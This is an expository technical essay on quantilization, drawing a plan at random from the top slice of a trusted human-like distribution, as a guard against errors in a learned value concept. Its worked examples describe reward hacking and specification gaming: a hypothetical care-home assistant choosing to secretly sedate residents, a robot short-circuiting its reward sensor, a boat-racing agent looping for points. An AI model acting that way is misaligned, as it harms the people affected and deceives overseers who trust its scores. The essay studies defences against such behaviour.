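# Quantilization as a guard against divergence between human and AI value concepts

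## Learned value concepts and the idea of sampling instead of maximizing

Quantilization is a rule for choosing actions when nobody can fully trust how an AI system scores its options. A system that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a probability distribution over options that people have some reason to trust, such as the plans that competent staff would write for the same job. It then draws one option at random from the best-scoring slice of that distribution, instead of picking the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety theory, published the idea in 2015.

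Designers of AI systems often cannot write down what people value, so they train a network on people's judgements, and the network learns a concept of value. That concept can match the human one in every case anyone has checked and still differ from it in situations unlike any in the training data. A hard search for the best-scoring plan tends to lead to such situations. Quantilization instead samples from a trusted distribution, in the hope that this will keep the system in situations similar to the training data.

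### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why the two concepts may not match. He models a person as an agent whose picture of the world is built from variables that cause one another. The person observes very few of them directly. Their eyes receive only light, from which they infer latent variables such as trees, cars and other people's moods. Human values are mostly about these inferred things. People want a friend to be happy, and a smile is only evidence of that, since it may be forced. People also want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, regardless of what they themselves believe about those strangers.

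An AI's model of the world may not contain a variable matching each thing people care about. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which correspond to nothing in an accurate model. By contrast, the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps anyone who notices it make predictions, so even an alien mind could recognize it. Wellbeing, dignity and consent presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

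To represent what people value, an AI could reason within the human's model of the world, but it would then make human mistakes about what will happen. It could instead reason within its own better model, but the quantities people care about may not be defined there. Asking people to rate outcomes does not solve this problem, because raters score only what they notice.

A capable system will probably learn what people mean by "wellbeing", as language models already use the word competently. But it can still choose its plans by some other quantity that its training happened to reinforce, and its behaviour depends on the concept it uses to score plans.

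Wentworth allows one major exception, an AI that purely mimics humans. Such a system can copy what people do without locating their values in its own model, and its problems are mostly unrelated ones caused by the shortcomings of the people it copies. Quantilization relies on this exception by taking its candidate plans from something close to imitation and using the doubtful value concept only to choose among them.

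### Two concepts that agree almost everywhere

Most of the notation below is Taylor's. Let f be the human value concept, which scores plans and their real consequences by what people value. Nobody can write f down in full. Let g be the learned value concept, the AI's internal stand-in for f, which it uses to score plans. The cost of a plan, c = g − f, is the amount by which g overrates it. The region of agreement is the set of plans and outcomes for which c is close to zero.

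In an invented example, a care home uses an AI assistant to plan its residents' week. The developers trained the assistant on records of past weeks, together with ratings of how well the residents were doing. In those records, residents who looked content nearly always were, so the assistant's learned concept of wellbeing came to depend heavily on contented faces. Let γ be the distribution of plans that the home's staff would write if asked. Almost all of these are ordinary plans about meals, visits and outings, which score about the same under g and f. But 1 plan in 10,000 calls for secretly putting a sedative in the evening drinks, which would fill the lounges with calm, contented faces. That plan has the highest g of all, though it is very bad by f.

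Suppose g gives the sedation plan 98 points and f gives it −100. The cost is then 198 points, but the plan is so rare that it adds only about 0.02 points to the average cost of a staff plan. A spot check that compared g with careful human judgement on 1,000 randomly drawn staff plans would miss the sedation plan about nine times in ten.

### Why a search for the highest score finds the errors

Since g = f + c, a plan can have a high g because it is good or because it is overrated. Among ordinary plans c hardly varies, so picking the plan with the higher g means picking the better plan. A maximizer, an agent that takes the plan with the highest g, compares every plan it can find, not just ordinary ones. A single plan with a large enough c beats all the good ones, however rare it is. Taylor pointed out in 2016 that even if g is guaranteed to be accurate on average over γ, that does not protect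 an agent that may choose something γ almost never produces.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the same thing with a text generator that has three possible outputs. It produces the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes acceptability, at a weight of 0.6, with a spurious feature on which the third output scores very high, giving rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward correctly ranks the first two outputs, which make up the 98 percent of cases that anyone is likely to see. But an optimizer chooses the third output, which has the highest reward even though it is the least acceptable.

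The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of goals and their measures, such as education and test scores, or health and step counts. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) describes one of several examples from machine learning, in which a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by circling through one boost repeatedly, without finishing the race.

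The designers of CoastRunners set its score by hand, but learned scores fail in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized language models against an imperfect reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. As the optimization grows stronger, the learned reward can keep rising while quality levels off and then falls. The study measured quality with a stronger reward model, so the result shows two learned scores diverging and is only indirect evidence about human preference.

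In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a highly capable agent that knows its environment completely and picks whatever policy scores highest under a proxy for the designer's wishes. The proxy scores only outcomes and may well be a network trained on people's choices. They prove that under certain conditions such an agent ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In their example, a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to pursue outcomes that may be unlike anything people know.

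The theorem assumes that nearly all the outcomes a powerful optimizer could reach are close to worthless, and that the present state of the world is much better than those outcomes. It also assumes perfect knowledge of the environment, which no real system has. Marklund and colleagues also show that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes, a result that points towards quantilization. A quantilizer leaves the agent's ability to predict and score plans unchanged, and instead limits how far its choice can depart from what γ would have produced.

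### The rule on ten plans

The rule is defined relative to γ, the base distribution. An agent that draws a plan directly from γ imitates the care home's staff, behaving like a randomly chosen member. A quantilizer has one setting, the fraction q of γ that it keeps. It draws from the top q of γ as ranked by g, and the plans it keeps have the same relative probabilities as before.

The table simplifies the care home example to ten invented plans. To keep the arithmetic simple, g and f agree exactly on nine of them. The last column shows what a quantilizer chooses with q at 10 percent.

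| Plan | Probability under γ | g | f | Probability at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative in the evening drinks | 0.01% | 98 | −100 | 0.1% |
| Each resident picks a daily activity, with a helper | 1.99% | 91 | 91 | 19.9% |
| Weekly visits from a nearby school | 3% | 88 | 88 | 30% |
| Music group and longer visiting hours | 10% | 84 | 84 | 50% |
| Garden walks every morning | 15% | 77 | 77 | 0 |
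| Lunch at smaller tables | 20% | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Film afternoons | 20% | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Present timetable, small changes | 15% | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| More television in the lounge | 10% | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Earlier bedtimes to ease the night shift | 5% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A quantilizer first sorts the plans by g, as the table does. If a plan's consequences are uncertain, its score is the average over the possible outcomes. The quantilizer then goes down the list, adding up the plans' probabilities under γ until the total reaches q, which is 10 percent here. Sedation, the chosen activities and the school visits come to 5 percent. The music group would bring the total to 15 percent, so the quantilizer keeps only half of its 10 percent and drops every plan below it. Finally, it divides each remaining probability by q so that they add up to one again. The school visits go from 3 percent to 30, and the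 music group's remaining 5 percent becomes 50.

Carey gives the exact formula, which in the present notation assigns each plan x a probability Q(x) as follows:

- Q(x) = γ(x)/q, if x ranks above the cut-off;
- Q(x) = 1 − S/q, if x is the plan at the cut-off, where S is the total probability under γ of all the plans above it;
- Q(x) = 0, if x ranks below.

Plans with equal scores can be ranked in any order. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ.

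The maximizer always chooses sedation, which scores −100 by the human concept. The imitator almost never sedates anyone, but it proposes a lot of television, and its average f is about 66.5. The quantilizer sedates in 1 case out of 1,000, ten times as often as the staff would, and its average f is about 86.4. The toy example favours the quantilizer because several good plans are near the top of the ranking and the only disaster is very rare under γ.

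The quantilizer's behavior depends heavily on q. At q = 100 percent it is the imitator. At q = 1 percent it chooses sedation 1 time in 100. At q = 0.01 percent the slice contains only the sedation plan, so the quantilizer does exactly what the maximizer does. As q approaches zero, Carey notes, it takes the best-scoring option in the support of γ, which is the set of options to which γ gives some probability. Whatever the value of q, the quantilizer never chooses a plan that no member of staff would ever write, even if that plan's g is higher than any in the table.

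A working system needs only a way to draw plans from γ, not a complete list of them. It can draw 10,000 plans, score each with g, keep the 1,000 that score highest and pick one of those at random, which approximates the rule at q = 10 percent. The drawback is that it discards most of the plans it draws and scores, and a larger share of them when q is smaller.

Quantilization is related to satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer with a threshold of 80 points would accept any of the top four plans in the table. Its rule has no reason to reject the sedation plan, which scores well above the threshold. A quantilizer also weights plans by how often people would write them, which counts against the sedation plan because people would rarely write it.

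### From incomplete goals to learned ones

Taylor first posted about quantilizers in September 2015 and again in January 2016, according to LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*. The first post presents the quantilizer as the best rule for an agent that must keep its expected cost within a fixed multiple of the cost of γ. The second recasts the agent's utility function as an estimate g of an unknown true objective f, and is the source of the letters f, g and γ. Taylor then presented the idea in a paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 AAAI conference. Carey calls it the first formal proposal for dealing with specification gaming, his term for high scores earned in ways the designer did not want. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

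Taylor wrote about incomplete utility functions. The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. γ, which might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, partly compensates for what the designers left out. People nearly always trade without crashing the market, so a system that samples from human-like trades is less likely to cause a crash, even if no one tells it to avoid one. MIRI also reports Taylor's reservations, the first being that the method depends strongly on how one specifies γ.

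Applying the rule to a learned value concept is a further step. The nearest precedent that Carey mentions is a 2017 paper by Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, who arrived at quantilization independently while working on planning. They scored each policy by the performance that a learned model of the world predicted for it. One can check such a prediction by carrying out the policy and measuring what happens. A learned concept of wellbeing can't be checked this way, because the measurement would need f.

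The algorithm uses g only to rank plans, so it works the same way whether a programmer wrote g or a network learned it. But the designers know less about c when g is learned. Someone who writes a utility function for a trading system can usually say what it leaves out, and can add a term for market crashes once a colleague points out the omission. The designers of a system with a learned g have no such list of omissions, because these depend on what the training data contained and how the network generalized from it, and the designers see only the scores, not the reasons for them. They therefore do not know where the region of agreement ends, or how much of γ lies outside it. In the care home example, the training records included no sedated residents, so nobody had a chance to notice that g was scoring faces.

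## The cost bound, and what it says about leaving the region of agreement

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's plans do at most 1/q times as much harm on average as plans drawn from γ, no matter where the region of agreement ends. This guarantees little harm only if plans from γ do little harm on average, so a designer still needs some idea of how often those plans go wrong.

### Deriving the bound

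Carey credits the result to Taylor and gives a line-by-line proof of a version that also allows g to underrate plans by a limited amount. The simpler version can be proved in three steps. As before, Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan x, and γ(x) is the plan's probability under the base distribution.

The first step is to show that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

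Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, for every plan x.

A plan above the cut-off has a probability of exactly γ(x)/q, and a plan below it has a probability of zero, so both are within the cap. The plan at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, 1 − S/q, where S is the total probability under γ of the plans above it. The quantilizer places the cut-off at the plan that brings this total to at least q, so S + γ(x) ≥ q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives γ(x)/q ≥ 1 − S/q, so this plan is within the cap too. In the care home at q = 10 percent, the music group is the plan at the cut-off. The cap would allow it a probability of up to 100 percent, and the rule gives it 50 percent.

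The second step multiplies both sides by the plan's cost c(x). If the cost is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction:

Q(x) · c(x) ≤ γ(x) · c(x)/q.

The third step adds this up over all plans. On the left, the sum is the average cost of the quantilizer's choice, written E_Q[c]. On the right, it is the average cost of a plan from γ, divided by q:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

Under Taylor's bound, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of γ at q = 10 percent and at most 100 times at q = 1 percent. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilization is optimal among the strategies that keep expected cost within this bound.

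In the care home, where only the sedation plan has a cost, the average cost under γ is 0.0198 points. At q = 10 percent, the bound on the quantilizer's average cost is 0.198 points. Its actual average cost is also 0.198, since it chooses sedation 1 time in 1,000.

The bound also gives a lower limit on the average of f, the quantity people care about. Since f = g − c, the quantilizer's average f is at least its average g minus E_γ[c]/q. The designers can measure the average g, which is about 86.6 at q = 10 percent. If they know that γ has an average cost of no more than 0.0198, they can conclude that the average f is at least 86.4 without computing f for any plan.

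MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, presents the same bound in terms of error. If g overrates plans from a trusted distribution by at most a known amount on average, it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most 1/q times that amount on average. The designers therefore do not have to trust any individual plan. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is still very likely to be good.

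The cap also holds for a system that draws 10,000 samples and picks at random from the best 1,000. On average the draws contain 10,000 × γ(x) copies of plan x, and each copy has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the final pick. The plan's overall probability is then at most 10 × γ(x), the same cap as before. Carey's experiments instead used neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. A network that imitates imperfectly may take some actions more often than the cap allows, and Carey warns that such a system can do worse than the guarantee.

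### From expected cost to the chance of an exit

None of the three steps depends on how g ranks the plans, or on c being the gap between g and f. The bound holds simultaneously for every cost that assigns each plan a nonnegative number. A designer can therefore choose a cost that directly measures whether a plan leaves the region of agreement.

Let the cost be 1 for a plan outside the region of agreement and 0 for a plan inside it. The average cost of a policy is then simply the probability that it chooses a plan outside the region, which is its exit probability. Write ε for the exit probability of γ. Taylor's bound becomes:

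exit probability of the quantilizer ≤ ε/q.

This corollary is derived here from Taylor's bound; Carey and MIRI give only the version for costs and errors. The corollary also covers plans with uncertain consequences, where the cost is the probability that the plan leads to an outcome outside the region. The proof is the same.

Being outside the region is different from being bad. Skipping residents' lunches to save money is a bad plan, but if g gives it a low score too, the two concepts agree about it and it lies inside the region. A quantilizer will drop it because of its low score. The plans outside the region that matter are those that g scores much too highly.

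In the care home, sedation is the only plan outside the region, so ε is 1 in 10,000. For several values of q, the table shows the limit and the quantilizer's average score on the ten plans.

| Fraction q | Limit on exit probability, ε/q | Average g | Average f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| 1% | 1% | 91.1 | 89.1 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 91.7 | 71.9 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 98.0 | −100.0 |

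At q = 0.01 percent the limit reaches 100 percent, so the corollary gives no protection. This happens whenever q is no larger than ε, because the whole top slice could then lie outside the region.

The last two columns show why this is dangerous in practice. As q shrinks, the average g keeps rising, and g is the only score the designers can see. The average f rises at first, peaks near q = 2 percent and then collapses. MIRI describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing an imperfect objective starts to backfire, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. Quantilization gives such a limit a definite form, but a designer who does not know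 ε cannot tell from the formula whether a given q is safe.

### Exits of different severity

The corollary counts every exit as equally bad, but real exits vary in how bad they are. Suppose 1 staff plan in a million would stop the residents' heart medicine because its side effects make them look tired, and several residents would die as a result. Suppose also that g overrates this plan by 50,000 points, compared with 198 for the sedation plan.

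Adding the medicine plan raises ε only from 100 to 101 in a million, so at q = 1 percent the limit on the exit probability rises from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. The expected cost changes far more. Sedation contributes 0.0198 points to the average cost of a staff plan and the medicine plan contributes 0.05, so the average more than triples, to about 0.07. At q = 1 percent the quantilizer's expected cost could be as high as 7 points. More than two thirds of that would come from the medicine plan, which the quantilizer chooses at most 1 time in 10,000.

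A low exit probability is therefore not enough to make γ trustworthy, because a bad enough outcome can dominate the expected cost however rarely it occurs. A designer can address this by applying the corollary separately to each level of severity. For any threshold, the quantilizer chooses plans that cost more than the threshold at most 1/q times as often as γ does. In this example, the limits are about 1 in 100 for all exits and 1 in 10,000 for exits that kill people, and the home can judge whether each is acceptable.

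### When the exit probability reaches the limit

ε/q is an upper limit, and the true exit probability can be much lower. It equals ε/q multiplied by the share of γ's exits that make it into the top slice. If every divergent plan outranks every other plan, and the slice has room for all of them, that share is 1 and the exit probability is exactly ε/q. The care home is such a case, since sedation has the highest score of all. If divergence has nothing to do with rank, the top slice contains only a fraction q of the exits. The two factors of q then cancel, and the exit probability stays at ε, the same as for γ.

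The limit can also be far above the actual exit probability. Suppose g overrates the television plan as well, because residents in front of a screen look settled when they are bored. Say f gives it 20 points instead of 45. The plan makes up 10 percent of γ, so ε rises from 0.01 percent to 10.01 percent. At q = 10 percent, ε/q is slightly more than 1, so the corollary guarantees nothing. But the television plan ranks ninth out of ten, so the quantilizer never chooses it. The actual exit probability is still 0.1 percent, all from sedation.

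Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a similar result for agents that learn from rewards. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. They call a state corrupt if the reward the agent observes there differs from the true reward. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, lists the states with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Its chance of ending up in a corrupt state is at most the number of corrupt states divided by the number of states on the list. This bound equals ε/q when γ gives every state the same probability. As they note, the bound also becomes meaningless once there are as many corrupt states as states on the list.

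For a world with 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the formula from Everitt and colleagues gives a best threshold of about 0.97 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. They assume that well-rewarded states are common, so at least 32 states clear the threshold, and the agent picks the corrupt one at most 1 time in 32. In the long run, it falls short of the best possible true reward by no more than about 0.06 per step. Under the same conditions, two agents that maximize expected reward, one of which tries to correct for corruption, can fall short by almost 1, the maximum. The result also depends on the agent being able to reach any state and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues admit is rarely true outside toy problems.

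They also point out that choosing at random would achieve nothing if the environment placed the corrupt states at random. Likewise, if divergence is unrelated to rank, the plan with the highest g is no more likely to be divergent than any other. A designer who believed this about the care home would expect even a maximizer to leave the region only 1 time in 10,000, and would have no reason to use a quantilizer. People usually use one because they believe that exits are concentrated among the highest-scoring plans. If they are right, the quantilizer's exit probability is close to ε/q.

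### Why learned concepts come close to the worst case

The simplest reason to expect this concentration is that overrating a plan moves it up the ranking, so a high score is partly a sign of a large error, even if the errors are unrelated to how good the plans are. MIRI's example is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the players the team picks will predictably be worse than that trend suggests.

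The second reason is that learned concepts can leave out things people care about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The pictures do not show it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. An AI that learns from such rankings has no reason to rate a plan lower for harm that the pictures do not show, and it has a reason to rate the plan higher if that harm frees resources that improve what they do show.

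Something similar happens in the care home. Staff can make residents happier only to a degree, because health, grief and personality set limits. Sedatives can make residents' faces look calm regardless of those limits. So the plans that produce the most contented faces will tend to be those that act on the faces directly, and the two concepts disagree about those plans. MIRI calls this extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimization pushes the choice out of the range where the measure and the goal correlate. MIRI adds that the problem is hard to anticipate because it may not appear under weak optimization.

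Everitt and colleagues observe the same pattern in their own examples, which include the robot in the shower and the boat that circles for points. In each case the agent prefers exactly the states with a false reward, which would be very unlikely if such states were scattered at random.

These arguments give reason to expect a result near the worst case, though seldom exactly the worst case. Some divergent plans will resemble the television plan, which g overrates but still rates as mediocre. A terrible plan needs a very large error to reach the top slice. In the care home at q = 10 percent, the cut-off is 84 points, so a plan that f rates at −100 reaches the slice only if g overrates it by at least 184. A learned concept whose errors are all small would admit plans that are slightly worse than they look, but no catastrophic ones. However, Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that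 errors are small everywhere, because all their examples violate it.

The case for concentration rests on examples and theory, not on any measurement of how many of γ's exits a real learned concept would rank near the top. The designers cannot see f, so they cannot find this out directly. It is prudent to treat ε/q as a forecast of how often the quantilizer will leave the region, although mathematically it is only an upper limit.

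### How far quantilization keeps the agent in the region

Quantilization limits how much more often an agent leaves the region of agreement than it would by sampling from γ, but it does not keep the agent inside. If γ assigns some probability to plans outside the region, a quantilizer can choose one on its first decision. When those plans rank highly, it will choose them more often than the people it imitates do.

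The limit's usefulness depends on how often people would come up with the divergent plan themselves. Some divergent plans are so strange that only a powerful search would find them. If people would write such a plan 1 time in a trillion, a quantilizer at q = 1 percent chooses it at most 1 time in ten billion, so the limit almost eliminates these plans. It protects less against harmful plans that people do come up with now and then, because multiplying their probability by 100 can make them a real danger.

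For the same reason, adding randomness to an agent's choices does not make it safe by itself. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many possible actions. One leads to an honest state with a nearly perfect reward, and all the others lead to a corrupt state where the observed reward is perfect but the true reward is zero. Agents that mostly maximize but sometimes act at random spend almost all their time in the corrupt state, since a random action will probably take them there. Their quantilizer chooses between the two states and ends up in the corrupt one only half the time. A quantilizer whose base distribution γ gave every action equal probability would do no better than the other agents, because almost all the actions lead to the corrupt state.

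The argument that a quantilizer is safe to use therefore depends on four premises. If they all hold, the agent is unlikely to leave the region of agreement, and the expected cost of its actions is low.

1. **γ rarely leaves the region of agreement at serious cost.** Both ε and the average cost under γ must be small enough to remain acceptable after division by q.
2. **No plan is more than 1/q times as likely under the agent's policy as under γ.** This is true of the exact rule and of picking from samples, but a network trained to imitate the top slice may violate it.
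3. **The cost of a plan is never negative.** The bound on expected cost needs this premise, so it can fail if g underrates some plans. The limit on exit probability does not need it, because an exit counts as 1 and anything else as 0.
4. **The agent makes one decision.** An assistant that plans every week of the year has 52 chances to leave the region, and the limit of ε/q applies to each of them separately.

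## Why the rule is optimal under ignorance, and how to choose the fraction

The cost bound holds for any policy that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, so many policies satisfy it. In January 2016, Taylor argued for choosing the quantilizer from among them when the designers know little about the errors in g. The same argument gives a value for q.

### A game against the worst possible errors

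Suppose the designers know only one thing about g, which is that on average over plans drawn from γ it misses f by at most k points:

E_γ[|g − f|] ≤ k.

They do not know which plans g misjudges, or by how much. In the care home, k is 0.0198 points, all of it from the sedation plan.

Taylor models this as a game in which the agent moves first and chooses a policy p, which assigns a probability to each plan. An adversary who knows p then picks, from the value concepts f that respect the limit, the one that gives the agent's choices the lowest average f. That lowest average is the policy's guarantee. As long as k is correct, the agent will do at least this well on average, whatever people really value. The agent looks for the policy with the highest guarantee. It can also do nothing, which counts as zero, and should do so if no policy has a guarantee above zero.

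The adversary, who chooses human values to make the AI system do badly, is a hypothetical used to check a policy against every f that fits what the designers know.

For some plans f could be higher than g, but the adversary never chooses this, because a plan that is better than it looks only helps the agent. So in the worst case the cost c = g − f is never negative, and its average over γ is at most k.

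### The proof in two steps

Start with a fixed policy p and ask how much harm the adversary can do to it. The adversary has an error budget of k. Putting one point of cost on plan x uses up γ(x) of that budget and lowers the agent's average by p(x). The harm per unit of budget is p(x)/γ(x), the probability ratio. The adversary therefore spends the whole budget on the plan with the largest ratio. If R is that largest ratio, the agent loses k · R, and its guarantee is

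E_p[g] − k · R.

An imitator has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so it loses only k. An agent that gives any probability to a plan that γ never produces has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that plan arbitrarily bad without using any budget.

Now fix the largest ratio at 1/q and look for the policy with the highest average g. No plan x may have a probability above γ(x)/q. Suppose a policy leaves one plan below this cap while it gives some probability to a plan with a lower score. Shifting a little probability from the lower plan to the higher one raises the average g without breaking the cap. Such shifts remain possible until the highest-scoring plans are all at their caps and their probabilities add up to one. The result is the quantilizer. Writing A(q) for the average g of the top fraction q, its guarantee is

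G(q) = A(q) − k/q.

MIRI's 2015 optimality result corresponds to the second half of this proof, where the designer has already chosen a cap. The 2016 version adds a penalty for loosening the cap, k points for each unit of R. This puts the gain and the loss in the same units, so the designer can compare different values of q.

### Why the agent has to draw at random

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a theoretical post, lists several places where randomness would help in designing an agent, including a compromise between picking the best result and imitating people. It notes that all of them face the standard objection that an average can never exceed the largest number in it. So for any particular f, at least one plan in the quantilizer's slice is as good as the random draw is on average, and an agent could choose that plan instead.

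The best plan depends on f, which the agent does not know. In Taylor's game, the adversary knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of the draw. If the policy always chooses the same plan, the adversary can put the cost on that plan.

In the care home example, the plan in which each resident picks a daily activity has a probability of 1.99 percent under γ and scores 91 points. An agent that always chose it would have a guarantee of about 90 points. But the table groups many versions of the plan that differ in dates, names and menus. If there are 10,000 equally likely versions, each has a probability of about 2 in a million under γ, and an agent that always chooses the same one makes it about 500,000 times as likely. The adversary can then put a cost of 9,950 points on that version without exceeding the budget. A quantilizer draws from all 10,000 versions, so dividing the plan more finely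 does not change its guarantee.

Scoring each plan on a mix of g and its likelihood under γ, then taking the plan with the best total, does not remove the need for randomness. With enough weight on likelihood, this rule would reject the sedation plan. But it still ends on a single plan, and in a large space of detailed plans even the most likely one is very improbable, so the adversary can overload it just as before. Alternating between rounds of imitation and optimization has the same weakness if the process finally settles on one plan. A penalty on the whole policy's distance from γ is different, because it can make a random draw the best choice. KL penalties, which developers use in training language models, are an example.

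The argument for randomness depends on the errors of g being fixed independently of the draw. If a care home reveals its random seed to an actual opponent who can then change the consequences of the chosen plan, randomness gives it no protection.

### How large the fraction should be

Suppose the scores of plans from γ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most plans are mediocre and high scores quickly become rare. Half of the plans score below 0.7, one plan in 100 scores above 4.6, and one in 10,000 scores above 9.2.

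The top fraction q begins at a score of ln(1/q). In an exponential distribution, the plans above any threshold exceed it by 1 point on average, so A(q) = 1 + ln(1/q). The guarantee becomes

G(q) = 1 + ln(1/q) − k/q.

Its derivative with respect to q is −1/q + k/q², which is zero at q = k. If k is below 1, this is the maximum, and the best guarantee is ln(1/k). The table gives the figures for k = 0.01.

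| Fraction q | Average g | Largest possible loss, k/q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 3.30 | 0.10 | 3.20 |
| 2% | 4.91 | 0.50 | 4.41 |
| 1% | 5.61 | 1.00 | 4.61 |
| 0.5% | 6.30 | 2.00 | 4.30 |
| 0.1% | 7.91 | 10.00 | −2.09 |
| 0.01% | 10.21 | 100.00 | −89.79 |

The quantilizer at q = 1 percent guarantees about 4.6 points, against 0.99 for imitation. Setting q ten times too high lowers the guarantee by 1.4 points, but setting it ten times too low lowers it by 6.7, to below zero. The losses differ because the average g grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, while the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q. Designers who are unsure of k should therefore assume a high value. If they choose q believing that k is 0.01, but the true average error is 0.1, the guarantee is actually about −4.4, whereas q = 10 percent would have given them 2.3.

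When k is 1 or more, the formula is highest at q = 1, so no quantilizer has a better guarantee than plain imitation. That guarantee is 1 − k, which is at most zero. Under Taylor's rule the agent would do nothing, if doing nothing really is worth zero.

### A stopping rule for any distribution of scores

A designer can find the best q for any distribution, not only the exponential. To compute the guarantee for a given q, the designer multiplies each plan's score by its probability under γ, adds up the results over the slice, subtracts k and divides by q. Because k stays the same as the slice grows, adding a plan raises the guarantee only if the plan scores above the current guarantee. The designer can therefore go down the ranking and add plans until the next one scores less than the guarantee. In the exponential example, the best guarantee, 4.6, is also the score at the cut-off.

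In the care home, a slice that contains only the sedation plan has a guarantee of −100. Adding the plan with the chosen activities raises the guarantee to 90.0. The next plan, school visits, scores 88 and would lower it, so the best q is 2 percent. The average f also peaks there. The designers can find this point from g, γ and k without knowing that sedation is the problem.

With a larger average error, the best slice of the same ten plans is wider:

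| Limit on average error, k | Best q | Guarantee | Guarantee of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0198 | 2% | 90.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 87.2 | 66.4 |
| 1 | 15% | 79.1 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 67.2 | 61.5 |

A wider slice includes worse plans, but the agent chooses each plan in it less often, so the adversary can do less harm with the same budget. The advantage over imitation shrinks from 23.5 points to less than 6 as k rises from 0.0198 to 5.

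### Why the slice includes the very top

Keeping the top of the ranking seems odd if the worst errors tend to have the highest scores. An agent could instead draw from the plans between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles.

Under Taylor's assumption, removing the top plans only lowers the guaranteed score. The adversary can move the loss to the plans that remain, and the maximum loss depends on the largest probability ratio, which does not fall if the slice keeps the same width. In the exponential example with k = 0.01, the plans between the top 1 percent and the top 2 percent also make up 1 percent of γ, so the possible loss is still 1 point. But their average score is 4.22 instead of 5.61, so the guarantee falls from 4.61 to 3.22.

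Cutting off the top makes sense if the designer knows more about the errors than a limit on their average. Suppose the agent skips the top 0.1 percent of plans and draws from the next 1 percent. Its average score is 5.27, and its guarantee is 4.27, about a third of a point below the best possible guarantee. If all the errors are in the top 0.1 percent, the agent avoids them and its average f is 5.27, compared with 4.61 for the ordinary quantilizer. So if the designer has good reason to expect errors at the top, as there is with learned concepts, a small cut protects against them with a fairly small reduction in the guarantee. The limit on average error alone does not justify a cut or show where to make it.

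More detailed knowledge can lead to other rules. If the designer knows exactly how errors and true values are distributed, they can compute the best percentile and take a plan from there without any randomness, but small mistakes about the distributions can move that percentile a long way. If the designer knows that large errors are exponentially rare under γ, a KL penalty has the best guarantee. The proof therefore shows only that quantilization is the best response when the designer knows a limit on the average error and nothing more about f.

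### Setting the fraction from a test of the learned concept

All this requires a value for k, which can come from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new cases from the distribution used to test it. Designers often obtain such a bound by holding back some labelled examples from training, measuring the model's error on them and adding a margin for sampling error. If the examples are plans drawn from γ, the bound limits the average error that appears in the formula. A more accurate g then allows a smaller q, so the amount of optimization depends on evidence of g's accuracy, and the designer can't just adjust q until the scores look good.

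The method also works when g gives a probability distribution over each plan's value instead of a single score. The loss is then the surprisal of the true value, −log φ(f(x)|x), where φ is the model's probability density. Surprisal can be negative, so the designer adds a constant C that makes it nonnegative. If the average surprisal over γ is at most B, the cost bound limits the average surprisal over the agent's choices, plus C, to (B + C)/q. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case across all value concepts that satisfy this limit. This policy is often a quantilizer, though sometimes it also leaves out plans at the very top, where the model's estimates are too uncertain.

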